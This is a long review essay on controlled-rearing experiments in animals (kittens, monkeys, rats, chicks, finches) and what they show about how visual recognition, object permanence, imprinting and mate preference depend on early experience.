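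Other evidence favours retuning. *Sparse Coding* also describes work by Sengpiel, Stawinski and Bonhoeffer, who photographed activity over large areas of cortex and found that the area responding to the experienced orientation had grown by roughly 60%. *Sensitivity Profile for Orientation Selectivity in the Visual Cortex of Goggle-Reared Mice* (Yoshida, Ozawa and Tanaka, 2012) measured the density of cells preferring each orientation after mice had worn vertical goggles for one week. The density of cells preferring other orientations fell, but the density of those preferring vertical rose, which loss alone would not have caused.

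Both probably happen, but to different cells. *Supranormal orientation selectivity of visual neurons in orientation-restricted animals* finds that cells are most likely to shift towards the experienced orientation if their original preference was close to it. A cell that prefers an edge 20 degrees from vertical still fires somewhat at a vertical one, so vertical goggles give it some activity to learn from. A cell that prefers horizontal edges gets almost none. The paper also finds that cells for the experienced orientation became more sharply tuned than normal.

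*Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence on the development* reviews evidence that cats and ferrets already have cells that prefer edges at a particular orientation when their eyes open, and that ferrets raised in the dark develop them too. In Gottlieb's terms, seeing edges maintains these preferences rather than inducing them. But many of the cells also come to prefer one direction of motion, firing at an edge moving left, for example, but not at one moving right. This preference is missing when the eyes open and develops only if the animal can see.

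Even then, what the animal sees may not determine what its cells prefer. *An early phase of instructive plasticity* describes an experiment in which young ferrets were shown scrambled motion for several hours. In ferrets with no earlier visual experience, cells became selective for the scrambled motion. In ferrets with one to ten days of ordinary vision, cells developed ordinary direction preferences instead. Earlier experience therefore changed what the animals learned from the same motion, much as hearing its own voice in the egg changes what a duckling learns from another species' call.

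### The kitten that walked and the kitten that rode

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein used ten pairs of kittens to test whether an animal has to move itself to learn from what it sees. One kitten in each pair wore a harness and walked around a central post inside a drum with striped walls. Bars and chains transferred its movements to a small gondola on the other side of the post, which carried the second kitten and kept it from walking. Both kittens therefore saw much the same changes in view, but only the walking kitten caused them.

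Eight of the pairs had lived in darkness until the active kitten was strong enough to pull the gondola, at 8 to 12 weeks old. The other two pairs had already spent some hours a day looking at patterned surroundings, in holders that kept them from moving around. All the pairs then spent three hours a day in the apparatus and the rest of the time in the dark.

The active kittens soon put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, blinked at an approaching hand and avoided the deep side of a *visual cliff*, a sheet of glass with a drop visible beneath one half. The passive kittens did none of these things at first, but after two days of moving freely in a lit room they could place their paws and avoid the drop.

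The passive kittens are a better comparison group than kittens kept in the dark would have been, because their eyes received stimulation similar to that of the active kittens. Held and Hein concluded that a kitten learns to guide its movements by sight from how the view changes with its own actions. The passive kittens could also have learned that the view had nothing to do with their actions and was not worth attending to. Their quick recovery fits either explanation. Under both, a complete record of what a kitten saw would not be enough to predict what it could do.

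### A year of single-colour light

A lemon looks yellow at noon and under a bedside lamp, although the light it sends to the eye is quite different. This invariance to changes in lighting is called *colour constancy*. To test whether monkeys need ordinary light to develop it, Sugita (2004), in *Experience in early infancy is indispensable for color perception*, raised four infants for nearly a year in a room lit only by monochromatic light (light of a single wavelength).

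Under such light, a red toy and a green one differ only in brightness. An eye that never received some wavelengths might deteriorate, which would spoil the experiment. Sugita explains in a Japanese summary of the study that he prevented this by changing the wavelength at random every minute, so that the light stimulated all three types of colour-sensitive cell in the retina. Over a day, the monkeys received a full range of wavelengths, but only one at a time.

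Afterwards the monkeys learned to pick out matching colours. Science News' *Lighting Up the Rainbow* reports that they needed three days of training with black, white and grey rectangles and three more with coloured ones, which shows that they understood the task and could see colour. But when they had to choose the colour most similar to a sample, they chose very differently from normal monkeys, and they picked a different coloured card when the lighting changed. Sugita describes their colour vision as "very much wavelength-dominated". The problems remained nine months after the monkeys had moved to a room with sunlight and fluorescent lamps.

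The monkeys lacked a specific kind of experience with colour, rather than all exposure to it. To judge the colour of a lemon under a lamp, the brain has to separate the effect of the lamp from the effect of the peel, which it can do by comparing the lemon with the things around it. In Sugita's room, every change of light altered the wavelength coming from everything at once, and the surfaces gave no sign of their different colours. The lighting varied a lot, but not in a way that let the monkeys learn what stays constant.

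### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Monkeys and people attend closely to faces, and adults of both have *face patches*, small areas of cortex that respond more to faces than to other things. Many researchers took this as evidence of a *predisposition*, a preference an animal shows before it has had the experience that could have taught it. To test this, researchers in two experiments raised macaques without letting them see faces, and the results seem to contradict each other.

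For *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) raised ten Japanese macaques for between 6 and 24 months without letting them see a face. He then showed them photographs and measured how long they looked at each. They preferred both human and monkey faces to other objects, and they could tell individual faces of either species apart. Each monkey then spent a month seeing either human or monkey faces. Afterwards, it readily told apart faces of the species it had seen but had marked difficulty with faces of the other species.

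Arcaro, Schade and colleagues compared three rhesus macaques raised without seeing faces with four that grew up among other monkeys (*Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, 2017). The staff who raised the deprived monkeys wore welders' masks. They handled and played with the infants several times a day, and gave them toys and moving, fur-covered substitute mothers. A curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, though the infants could hear and smell them. All three deprived monkeys later joined groups of other juveniles without trouble, so general distress is unlikely to explain the brain scan results.

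Normal monkeys are not born with face patches. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* reports repeated scans of four infants, in which the patches emerged gradually over the first five or six months. By 200 days, the normally raised monkeys in the 2017 study reliably had four or five of them. In the deprived monkeys, the same places responded weakly and inconsistently to faces, or not at all. These monkeys still had areas for bodies, scenes and hands in the usual places, and their hand areas were if anything larger than normal, averaging 311 cubic millimetres against 202. The deficit was therefore specific to faces, which the monkeys had not seen.

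Arcaro and colleagues also tracked where the monkeys looked in 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands. All four normal monkeys looked more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. The deprived monkeys had spent their lives with people whose faces they could not see and who used gloved hands to feed and play with them.

### Do the two face studies conflict?

Sugita's finding that deprived monkeys could discriminate faces is compatible with scans that found no face patches in deprived monkeys, because the studies mostly measured different things. A scan that finds no face patch shows that no area of cortex responds consistently more to faces than to objects. The relevant areas in the deprived monkeys still responded to faces, but less than to hands or objects. A monkey might well tell two faces apart using the same cells it uses to tell two toys apart.

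The results on looking are harder to reconcile, but the choices differed here too. Sugita's monkeys chose between faces and objects, while the monkeys in the later study could look at faces or hands in the pictures. Both results are consistent with monkeys preferring hands to faces, and faces to other objects.

Arcaro and colleagues instead argue that Sugita's statistics fail to support his conclusion, because the differences in looking and in discrimination were significant for his normal monkeys but not for his deprived ones. If so, his evidence for a predisposition is weaker than his summary implies. But in such small groups, a nonsignificant difference is also poor evidence that there is no preference.

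Age at testing also complicates the 2017 study. The deprived monkeys saw no pictures of faces until they were 90 days old, because showing them earlier would have ended the deprivation. By then they had had three months to learn to look at hands. *Face processing in animal models*, a review that defends an inborn mechanism, cites other work in which rhesus macaques raised without faces showed a rough sensitivity to them at three weeks. An early preference might fade if the infant sees no faces. Arcaro and colleagues reply that a predisposition that needs experience to survive is weak and hard to distinguish from learning. But an infant with even a weak predisposition to look at faces would see more of them in its first weeks, which could affect what it learned next.

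They propose that something like this happens without any inborn interest in faces. Newborn macaques already have a map of the visual field throughout their visual cortex. One strip of it handles whatever the animal looks at directly, and other parts handle the surroundings. The infant learns to look straight at faces because they belong to whoever feeds and protects it, which makes them rewarding. Faces then repeatedly activate the strip for central vision, and cells there begin to specialise in them. Scenes fill the whole view and activate the parts for the edges of vision. This would explain why face patches form in the same places in every normal monkey, and why they do not form in a monkey that sees no faces. The deprived monkeys' maps were normal, as the proposal requires. However, the findings would also fit an inborn face area that deteriorates without use. The authors acknowledge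 this, but argue that this alternative is close to unfalsifiable.

Later exposure to faces only partly reversed the effects of deprivation. *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning* reports recordings from three face-deprived monkeys that had since spent years seeing faces. Those with two or three years of exposure still looked more at hands, while the one with five years had lost this bias. None of the three had developed normal face cells, so looking behaviour can become normal while the brain activity behind it does not. Their cells responded to a mixture of faces and hands, and the cells' activity did not indicate which monkey was in a picture or whether it was making a threat. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* suggests that there may be a critical window for forming face areas, or that the deprived monkeys' visual habits had become too different.

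### Rats raised on scrambled video

Most of these experiments kept animals from seeing a particular kind of thing. Matteucci and Zoccolan (2020), in *Unsupervised experience with temporal continuity of the visual environment is causally involved*, instead changed the order in which animals saw images. Matteucci, Piasini and Zoccolan (2024), in *Unsupervised learning of mid-level visual representations*, describe how newborn rats lived in darkness throughout the visual cortex's sensitive period, except for regular sessions in a transparent cage surrounded by monitors. One group watched natural films, and the other watched the same films with the frames scrambled.

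The researchers then recorded from two types of cell in the primary visual cortex. A *simple cell* responds to an edge at a particular orientation and place, and stops if the edge moves slightly. A *complex cell* responds to an edge of its preferred orientation anywhere within a small region, which is a basic form of position invariance. The rats raised on scrambled films had considerably fewer complex cells, and the ones they had were worse at signalling an edge's orientation when its position changed. Their simple cells were normal and as sharply tuned as the other group's.

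So continuous motion mattered for the invariance but not for the preference for a particular orientation. *A Structured Model of Video Reproduces Primary Visual Cortical Organisation* had predicted half of this years earlier, using a model that learns from video. Simple cells should still develop when the frames are out of order, because each frame contains edges to learn from. Cats raised under a flashing strobe light, which breaks up motion, had also kept the basic structure of their simple cells, though the cells responded to a wider area.

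### Treating what comes next as the same thing

The rats' results fit the theory behind the chick experiments on motion, that a brain treats images close together in time as views of one thing. To explain how cells could do this, researchers usually start from *Hebbian learning*, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which the connection between two cells grows stronger when both are active at once. Hebbian learning cannot easily produce a complex cell. Suppose a cell has a strong connection from a simple cell that detects vertical edges at position A, and a very weak one from a simple cell that detects them at position B. When an edge moves from A to B, the cell fires but goes quiet before the input from B becomes active, so the connection from B does not grow stronger.

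In 1991 Peter Földiák proposed a small change, the *trace rule*. The strengthening depends on how active the receiving cell has been recently, and not just on how active it is now:

change in connection = learning rate × activity of the input × recent activity of the receiving cell

Suppose the cell has a trace of its recent activity, which is the average of its present activity and the trace's previous value. When the edge is at A, the cell fires with strength 1, and its trace rises from 0 to 0.5. When the edge reaches B, the cell stops firing, but its trace is still 0.25, so the connection from B grows a little. After enough edges have passed, the cell responds at B as well as at A.

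When the film is scrambled, the frame after a vertical edge at A is as likely to contain a horizontal edge at B, or no edge, as a vertical one, so the rule strengthens many different connections without favouring the useful ones. Simple cells can still develop from the patterns within single frames.

*Slow feature analysis* turns the same idea into a goal, which is to convert each frame of a film into a number that changes as little as possible from one frame to the next. A constant would meet this goal but carry no information, so the method also requires the number to vary by a fixed amount over the whole film. As a mug turns, the brightness at any one point on the retina flickers, but the mug stays present until someone takes it away, so the method tends to produce a number that tracks whether the mug is there. Applied to natural films, the method yields responses like those of complex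 cells, and computer scientists have trained vision models on similar principles.

Retinal waves may explain why the rats still had some complex cells. Before a mammal's eyes open, these waves of spontaneous activity move smoothly across its retina, even in the dark. *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells* shows that simulated waves are enough to produce complex cells in a model. The rats could also have seen some smooth motion by moving their eyes and heads while a frame was on the screen.

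The best evidence that brains link successive images comes from experiments that teach an animal something false. In work that Matteucci and colleagues review, Li and DiCarlo showed monkeys an object at a certain position and replaced it with another whenever they moved their eyes towards it. Within a few hours, cells that had preferred the first object at that position preferred it less, and some came to prefer the second. The amount and timing of the monkeys' reward made no difference. Similarly, people who watch a head turn while its face gradually changes into someone else's tend to treat the two faces as views of one person.

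The chicks that did badly after seeing an object move unsmoothly fit this account less well than they first seem to. Each chick saw only one object, so even in a jumpy sequence, every view was followed by another view of the same object. A rule that linked successive images would therefore have linked the right ones. Smoothness must have helped in some other way, perhaps because learning is easier when successive images overlap. Some studies of people find that views in random order improve recognition, while others find that the change has to be gradual. The rats and chicks are also hard to compare, because nobody tested the rats' object recognition or recorded from the chicks' cells.

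Age affects this kind of learning too. The monkeys whose cells changed within hours were adults, and the cells were in a late stage of visual processing that deals with whole objects. When other researchers tried a comparable swap in adult rats, cells in the primary visual cortex kept their orientation preferences. Matteucci and colleagues infer that the brain settles its basic edge detectors early in life but keeps revising the later stages built on them. The inference is plausible but rests on a comparison between two species and two kinds of stimulus. *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* describes the evidence for learning without rewards or instruction in the cortex as "limited to a few indirect observations". The scrambled films show that complex cells depend on continuity, but not which rule the cells follow.

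## Chicks raised in worlds that break the rules of objects

When Li and DiCarlo repeatedly swapped one object for another as monkeys moved their eyes, cells in the monkeys' brains adjusted to the false pairing within hours. In one experiment with newly hatched chicks, by contrast, the chicks saw a hidden object turn up in an impossible place thousands of times and still searched for it where it should have been.

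*Object permanence* is the expectation that an object still exists when it is out of sight, and that it can only move along an unbroken path. Someone who sees a cat walk behind a sofa expects to find it there, not in a wardrobe across the room. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that infants lack this expectation until they are eight or nine months old, because younger ones do not search for hidden things. Later researchers gave infants easier tasks, or measured where they looked, and found signs of it within the first few months. But a baby of that age could have learned it or had it all along, as *Origins of Knowledge* points out. A chick can search on foot within days of hatching, and an experimenter can make sure that it has never seen one object hide another.

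According to *Thinking chickens*, a review of research on chicken cognition, chicks as young as two days old pass some tests with completely hidden objects but not others. In some experiments, they had trouble working out where a ball had stopped from the direction it was moving when it disappeared, even though they had imprinted on it. In another, chicks that had imprinted on a ball chose the correct screen.

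### Searching behind the right screen

In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) added video-game software to the Woods' automated chambers so that a chick's own movements could start each test. For the first four days, each of eight chicks saw a red, three-lobed object moving around an otherwise empty grey virtual room, so the object never went behind anything.

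The tests ran on days 5 to 10. In each one, the object appeared at the far end of the chamber. When the chick walked over to it, two striped screens rose from the virtual floor, one on each side of the object. In the easier tests, the object then moved behind one of the screens. In the harder tests, called *invisible displacement*, one of the screens slid to the middle, covered the object and slid back, as if carrying the object with it. The object stayed out of sight for two minutes while the software recorded which screen the chick stood near. Each chick completed 1,351 tests on average.

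The chicks spent more time by the correct screen in both kinds of test. During the first minute, all eight did so reliably when the object had moved, and seven of the eight did when the screen had moved. By the second minute they had only a weak preference, so a chick can apparently track a hidden object for about a minute.

A chick could pass both tests by going to the side where something last moved. In the easier test, the object moved last, as it went behind the correct screen, and in the harder one, the correct screen moved last. Chicks may well find hidden things in a farmyard this way, but it requires less of them than keeping a hidden object in mind.

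### The object that came back in the wrong place

In the second experiment, Wood and colleagues tried to contradict the expectation. Eight new chicks spent four days watching the same red object. A grey screen rose on each side of it, the object moved behind one of them, and after a pause of up to 20 seconds the screens dropped. Four of the chicks were raised in a "natural" world, where the object was always behind the screen it had gone behind, and the other four in an "unnatural" world, where it was always behind the opposite screen.

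The object's return was equally predictable in both worlds, so a chick that learned from what it saw in the unnatural world should have waited at the opposite screen. In the tests, on days 5 to 8, the screens never dropped, so the chicks got no further evidence. Half of the tests used screens of a new colour. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time by the screen where the object had gone, including the four that had never seen it come back there.

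Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence is an inductive bias. On their account, chicks apply it to events they have never seen, and it limits what they can learn from the events they do see.

The chicks' evidence was less one-sided than the paper's phrase "not a single non-violation" suggests. The unnatural world broke the rules only behind the screens. In both worlds, chicks must have turned away from an object many times, lost sight of it, and turned back to find it where it had been or a little further along.

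The chicks also had nothing to gain by choosing the correct screen, because during rearing the object came back within half a minute wherever the chick was standing. A chick might have expected the object to appear on the right and still stood on the left, where it last saw it. The cameras recorded only where the chicks went, so the recordings would not reveal that expectation.

It is also unclear whether chicks can learn any rule of this kind by watching. In the Woods' earlier study of sequences, chicks that had watched a fixed order of shapes for a week showed no sign of having learned it. If chicks are generally poor at learning what will appear next, their failure to learn the unnatural rule is weak evidence about object permanence in particular. It would have helped to include a third group for which the colour of a screen indicated where the object would turn up and nothing moved in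 an impossible way.

### Four chicks and thousands of tests

Each chick in the second experiment completed 1,661 tests on average, so there is little doubt that these four chicks from the unnatural world preferred the natural screen. How well this result generalizes to other chicks depends on the number of birds tested.

If half of all chicks would adapt to the unnatural world, the chance of picking four that would not is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. If only a quarter would adapt, the chance is (3/4)⁴, or about 32%. So most chicks probably would not adapt, but a sizeable minority might.

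With only four chicks in each group, the study also can't show that the two upbringings had the same effect. Wood and colleagues call the two groups' behaviour nearly identical, and the effect sizes over the full two minutes were similar, at 2.29 for the natural world and 2.00 for the unnatural one. But in the first minute they were 5.59 and 2.48, so the chicks from the unnatural world either had a weaker preference or differed more from one another. Growing up in the unnatural world may have weakened the chicks' expectation without overturning it.

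The experiment also tested only one amount of contrary experience, thousands of events over four days. In *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence* (2024), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says he has no idea whether that should count as a lot or a little.

Wood and colleagues released the study as a preprint in February 2024, and there seems to be no journal version or replication by another laboratory. The first experiment is better supported, because other laboratories had already found that chicks search for real hidden objects. The second relies on a handful of birds from one laboratory, and Lemaire failed to reproduce another of that laboratory's findings, the preference for slow objects. I think the second result is striking, but somebody should repeat the experiment with more chicks.

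### Jumps in plain sight

Some broken rules do affect chicks. In *Using automated controlled rearing to explore the origins of object permanence*, Prasad, Wood and Wood (2019) found that chicks developed object permanence within a few days even if they had never seen one object hide another, but chicks raised with an object that visibly jumped from place to place did not develop it.

This makes it harder to accept Wood and colleagues' claim that object permanence develops before hatching. In both of their experiments, the chicks watched a smoothly moving object for four days before the first test, and Prasad and colleagues think that seeing smooth motion helps object permanence develop. In Gottlieb's terms, smooth motion might induce the expectation, or it might maintain one that the chick already had at hatching. Testing chicks within hours of their first sight of an object would help decide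 between these possibilities.

The chicks that saw visible jumps may also have failed the hiding test because they could not recognise the object or follow it across an open room. A chick with either problem will fail whether or not it expects hidden objects to persist. Chicks raised with non-smooth motion are also bad at recognising colours and shapes.

### Chicks that pecked beside the grain

Older experiments contradicted a different expectation, that things are where they appear to be. Eckhard Hess, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, described the best known of them in *Space Perception in the Chick*, published in Scientific American in 1956. He fitted newly hatched chicks with hoods containing prisms, which shifted everything they saw to one side. A photograph on Google Arts & Culture shows a hooded chick pecking at the air beside a map pin, where the prisms make the pin appear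 to be. According to *Chickens Never Learn*, Bloom's humorous retelling, chicks with normal vision soon pecked accurately, while those with prisms kept missing their food. Hess concluded that the chicks with prisms did not learn to correct their aim. People, by contrast, adapt to distorting lenses within minutes, according to a psychology textbook from Macmillan.

Later work suggests that chicks do learn something from prisms. Rossi (1969), in *Primacy of the negative aftereffect over positive adaptation in prism adaptation*, raised chicks in prisms from the day they hatched and then replaced the prisms with clear plates. On the sixth day, the chicks missed in the direction opposite to their errors with the prisms on. This *after-effect* implies that they had begun to compensate, although their errors with the prisms on had not measurably shrunk. On the fourth day, they showed neither an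 after-effect nor smaller errors with the prisms on. Rossi also mentions an earlier report of chicks that corrected their aim by the eighth day.

Practice mattered as well as age. Rossi (1972), in *Population density and food dispersion on the development of prism‐induced aftereffects*, raised 124 chicks with prisms and found the after-effect on the seventh day only in those that lived in large groups, probably because chicks peck more in company. A researcher who tested younger chicks, or chicks that had pecked less, could easily have concluded that the chicks couldn't learn. The chicks from the unnatural world lived alone and were five to eight days old when tested.

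Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, gave chicks a stronger reason to change. He put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a narrow runway where a motor moved the food cup in whichever direction the chick walked. For half the chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they had to walk further than usual to reach it. For the others, it moved twice as far as they did. If the cup was 20 centimetres ahead and the chick walked 10 centimetres towards it, the cup moved 20 centimetres and the gap grew to 30. To reach the cup, the chick had to walk 20 centimetres away from it, while the cup followed 40 centimetres and caught up.

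Most of these chicks kept driving the cup away by chasing it for ten days. They reached it on 22% of trials when all their visible surroundings moved with the cup, and on 35% when the cup moved alone. The chicks whose cup moved half as far succeeded on 94% and 99% of trials in the same two conditions. When Hershberger turned the motor off, every group succeeded on at least 96%, so the unsuccessful chicks were neither too weak nor too frightened to walk to their food.

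One chick found a way round the problem. It stood sideways, looked at glitter tape above the cup rather than the cup itself, and sidestepped until the tape was straight in front of it. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. But if it lowered its head in the wrong place and saw the cup, it chased the cup away like the others. Experience had changed where this chick looked, but it still tended to walk towards food it could see. A chick from the unnatural world may be equally unable to stay away from the place where its object vanished.

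### A bias in the learning rule

Wood and colleagues suggest that a learning rule called *spike-timing-dependent plasticity* could favour object permanence. Under this rule, the connection between two brain cells changes according to the timing of their signals, and typically grows stronger when the first cell fires just before the second. Like the trace rule, it links things that happen close together in time. An object that glides across a chick's view activates one group of cells after another, so the chick's brain can easily learn that objects move along continuous paths.

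The rule might also explain why visible jumps did harm when hidden ones did not. An object that jumps in plain sight appears in two places in quick succession, so the rule will link them. In the unnatural world, the object was out of sight for seconds before it reappeared, far too long for a rule that depends on small fractions of a second. But the same delay would have kept the chicks from using this rule to learn that an object comes back from behind the screen that hid it. They would have had to extend what they had learned from visible motion to an object they could no longer see.

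### Practice before hatching

A chick that hatches in darkness may already have had some visual training from retinal waves, the activity that crosses the retina before an animal can see. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along an unbroken path, much like an object. *ReWaRD* (2023) describes evidence from mice that some waves resemble the flow of the scene an animal will later see as it moves, and so prepare its brain to detect motion.

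Two studies have used artificial neural networks to test what can be learned from waves of spontaneous neural activity. Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry*, trained networks on films of waves in mouse retinas and on simulated waves. The training made a network's responses to consecutive frames more alike and its responses to frames from different waves less alike. The researchers then kept the trained network unchanged and taught only a new final layer to label ordinary photographs. Training on waves helped most with recognising a picture that had shifted horizontally or vertically. It helped only a little with recognising a picture that had changed colour or naming the kind of thing a picture showed. When the frames were in random order, training on waves left the network worse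 at recognising shifted pictures than a network without such training.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, simulated waves using settings for chicks. They trained transformers, a kind of network with few built-in assumptions about space, on up to 160,000 images of these waves. After training, the early layers were sensitive to the orientation of lines, and later layers grouped objects by shape, whereas an untrained network grouped them by colour. The shift from colour to shape may be less impressive than it sounds, since training on waves presumably does little to make a network sensitive to colour.

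Neither study tested object permanence, and waves may not be able to teach it. A wave that dies out does not reappear from behind anything, so waves could teach a brain that things move continuously but not that they still exist when out of sight. Both studies also used a training method that treats neighbouring frames as alike. The results therefore show what waves and the method's bias towards continuity can do together, but they can't be used to determine which matters more.

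If the expectation does come from waves, something must keep later evidence from changing it. Wood and colleagues propose that a sensitive period ends early, after which the expectation is hard to change. They suggest giving artificial networks a similar early stage of training.

### A routine that does not learn

Byrnes suspects that learning has nothing to do with it. He divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch, such as the cortex, and parts with fixed, evolved routines, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus. One part of the brainstem, the *superior colliculus*, contains a map of the visual field and turns an animal's eyes and head towards sudden sights and sounds. Birds have a similar structure called the optic tectum.

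Byrnes imagines that each point on this map holds an estimate of the likelihood that something worth approaching is there. New sights update the estimates, motion in the scene moves them across the map, and the animal goes where the estimate is high. When the red object slips behind the left screen, the high estimate stays on the left, so the chick stays there too. In the harder test, the sliding screen would move the estimate with it. The routine keeps no record of where objects eventually reappear, so a chick could watch the unnatural world for months without changing its behaviour.

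He offers this as a hunch in a "quick sloppy blog post", and he could not confirm that the superior colliculus moves its estimates in this way. He notes that rats without a cortex can still swim to a platform they can see. The visible jumps are the hardest finding for him to explain, because a chick's upbringing should not damage a fixed routine. Seeing the jumps may instead have kept the chicks from learning which object to approach, and other parts of the brain could handle that learning.

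### How to tell the explanations apart

The simplest experiment would shorten the time the object spends out of sight in the unnatural world. If the learning rule is responsible, chicks should begin to wait at the opposite screen once the gap is a small fraction of a second. If a sensitive period ended before hatching, or if the routine is fixed, neither the shortest gap nor weeks of extra experience should make a difference.

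Another experiment would be to disrupt the retinal waves inside the egg. If the waves teach the expectation, chicks should hatch without it, though smooth motion after hatching might make up for the loss if the learning rule is enough by itself. If the expectation comes from a fixed routine, it should survive the disruption. But Ligeralde and colleagues cite evidence that the waves also guide the growth of connections from the retina to the superior colliculus, so a chick might fail because it missed the training or because its visual map was badly wired. The experimenter would need to check that the chick could still find objects in plain view.

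Researchers could also test Byrnes's idea directly by temporarily silencing the visual areas of a chick's forebrain after it had imprinted. If the chick still went to the correct screen, those areas would not be necessary for the behaviour. If it failed, it might only have stopped recognising the object. Work on mice suggests that separating the two systems is feasible. *Novel visuomotor adaptation paradigm reveals a role of visual cortex* (2026) reports that mice in prism goggles gradually adapt to a shift of their whole visual field. Amphibians do not adapt in this way. In the mice, the superior colliculus guides turning, but the visual cortex plays a part in the adaptation.

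A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested a test that needs no surgery. The object the chick has imprinted on goes behind one of two screens, and then a second object comes out from behind that screen and goes behind the other. The commenter predicted that the second object would draw the chick's attention to the other screen. The chick could make that mistake if the motion it sees shifts its estimate of where the imprinted object is, but it would stay at the first screen if it remembered which object had gone where.

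## Rearing experiments on attachment, fear and helping

A chick searches for its hidden object only because it wants to be near that object. The Woods used this attachment to test what chicks recognise and expect, but the attachment is also a disposition. Rearing experiments can show how far an animal's upbringing determines what it becomes attached to, fears or helps.

### What a chick prefers before it imprints

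A newly hatched chick will imprint on almost any conspicuous moving object if it sees nothing else, but it has preferences when given a choice. Chicks with no visual experience tend to approach three dark blobs arranged like two eyes and a beak rather than the same blobs upside down. They also prefer dots that move like the joints of a walking animal to dots that move in other ways, and an object that speeds up and slows down to one that moves steadily. These predispositions affect which object the chick stays near in its first hours and therefore gets to know. The chick then imprints on the details of that object, such as the markings of a particular hen, which it could not know in advance.

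Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* (2026) describes early preferences like these as widespread among newborn animals, but weak and short-lived. This is puzzling because a chick that fails to find its mother will probably die, so one might expect evolution to have given it a strong preference for anything like a hen.

*Multiple weak biases support adaptive choices without prior experience* (Versace and de Bivort, 2026) offers a mathematical model of why several weak preferences could serve a chick better than one strong one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a chick could approach any of 1,000 things, ten of which are hens. If 80% of the hens and 10% of the other things look reddish, there will be eight reddish hens and 99 other reddish things. A chick that approached anything reddish would find a hen only about 7% of the time.

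Suppose that the same percentages apply to moving upwards and to having a face-like pattern, and that the three cues occur independently. Then 39% of things that are reddish and move upwards are hens, rising to 84% of things with all three features. A strong preference for any one cue would therefore lead the chick to many wrong objects. Weak preferences do little harm separately, but can add up to a strong attraction when the cues occur together. Versace and de Bivort call the strategy self-supervised because the chick relies on its own biases and its surroundings, without a teacher.

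The model also predicts that evolution should favour cues that are common in the target and rare elsewhere. If half of all other things were reddish, a reddish thing would be a hen less than 2% of the time, and a preference for red would be almost useless.

Combining cues helps less when they aren't independent, and often they aren't. A chick's siblings also have faces and move like animals, so these two cues do little to distinguish a hen from a sibling. The distinction matters because a hen provides more warmth and protection. To make it, the chick would need another cue, such as colour or clucking.

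The model shows why weak preferences could be useful, but it doesn't show that chicks combine them this way. Researchers could test this by showing naive chicks each cue alone and then in combination. If the model is right, a preference that seems negligible in a test of one cue could still greatly affect a chick's life by helping to determine what it imprints on.

### Finches that courted their foster parents' species

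Early experience can also affect whom a bird courts as an adult, an effect ethologists call *sexual imprinting*. *The Influence of Early Experience Upon the Development of Social Behavior* (Immelmann, 1975) describes experiments with zebra finches and Bengalese finches, two species that will raise each other's young. Immelmann moved eggs or hatchlings of one species into the nests of the other. Once the young could feed themselves, he kept them alone until they were mature. Each male then took 12 half-hour tests with a female of each species, and met different females every time.

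All the males, 68 zebra finches and 17 Bengalese finches, courted mostly or only the species that had raised them. Females of that species mostly tried to get away, while females of the males' own species usually responded eagerly.

To find out when this preference forms, Immelmann moved young zebra finches from their own parents to Bengalese parents at different ages. Males he moved before day 15 later courted Bengalese females, those he moved after day 20 courted zebra finches, and those he moved in between varied. Zebra finches do not begin to court until they are about 60 days old, so the disposition can exist for weeks before the bird shows it.

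Seeing their own species had little effect on the males' preference. Another 34 male zebra finches grew up with Bengalese parents while other zebra finches lived in full view in the neighbouring cages, and they also preferred Bengalese females. Immelmann attributed the preference to the chick's bond with whoever feeds it.

Birds do seem to have some preference for their own species, though. Immelmann also had 21 male zebra finches raised by pairs of one zebra finch and one Bengalese finch. As adults, 17 of them preferred zebra finch females, three preferred Bengalese females and one had no preference. He concluded that zebra finches have an unlearned preference for their own kind, perhaps for its calls. This preference seemed stronger in females. Of eight females that grew up with Bengalese finches, only five spent more time near Bengalese males, while two came to prefer zebra finch males,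 which they had never seen before the tests.

*Behavioural Differences Between Zebrafinch and Bengalese Finch (Foster) Parents Raising Zebrafinch Offspring* points out that this argument assumes both kinds of parent treat a zebra finch chick alike. If zebra finch parents fed the chick more, it could have formed a stronger bond with them through experience alone. Gottlieb's ducklings suggest that the chick could also learn from its own voice, which it still hears when raised among Bengalese finches.

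Imprinting may determine which species a bird prefers but little else. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Ornithology raised more than 350 zebra finches with unrelated foster parents of their own species to separate inherited from learned preferences in females. Judging by the title of the Max Planck Society's *Fathers are no role models*, daughters did not base their choice of mate on their foster fathers.

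### A preference that a test may have fixed

Immelmann believed that sexual imprinting could not be reversed after about day 40. He took 14 male zebra finches that had already shown a preference for Bengalese females and housed each with a female zebra finch, out of sight and hearing of Bengalese finches. Most eventually accepted their mates, and some pairs raised several broods, including one pair that raised nine. The males cared for their young normally. After 3 to 46 months, Immelmann repeated the choice tests, and the males still preferred Bengalese females. Someone who had watched only their family life would probably have predicted a preference for zebra finches.

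However, these males had already met Bengalese females in the first round of tests, which may have helped to fix the preference. In *Stabilization of Sexual Preferences by Sexual Experience in Male Zebra Finches*, Bischof and Clayton (1991) raised zebra finches with Bengalese parents and kept the males alone from day 40 to day 100. Each male then spent a week with a female of one species and, after a short break, a week with a female of the other.

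Ten males met the zebra finch female first. In later tests with unfamiliar females, four of them preferred zebra finches, four preferred Bengalese finches and two had no preference. Males that met the Bengalese female first directed an average of 85% of their songs to Bengalese finches. Males with zebra finch parents nearly always sang to zebra finches, whichever female they had met first.

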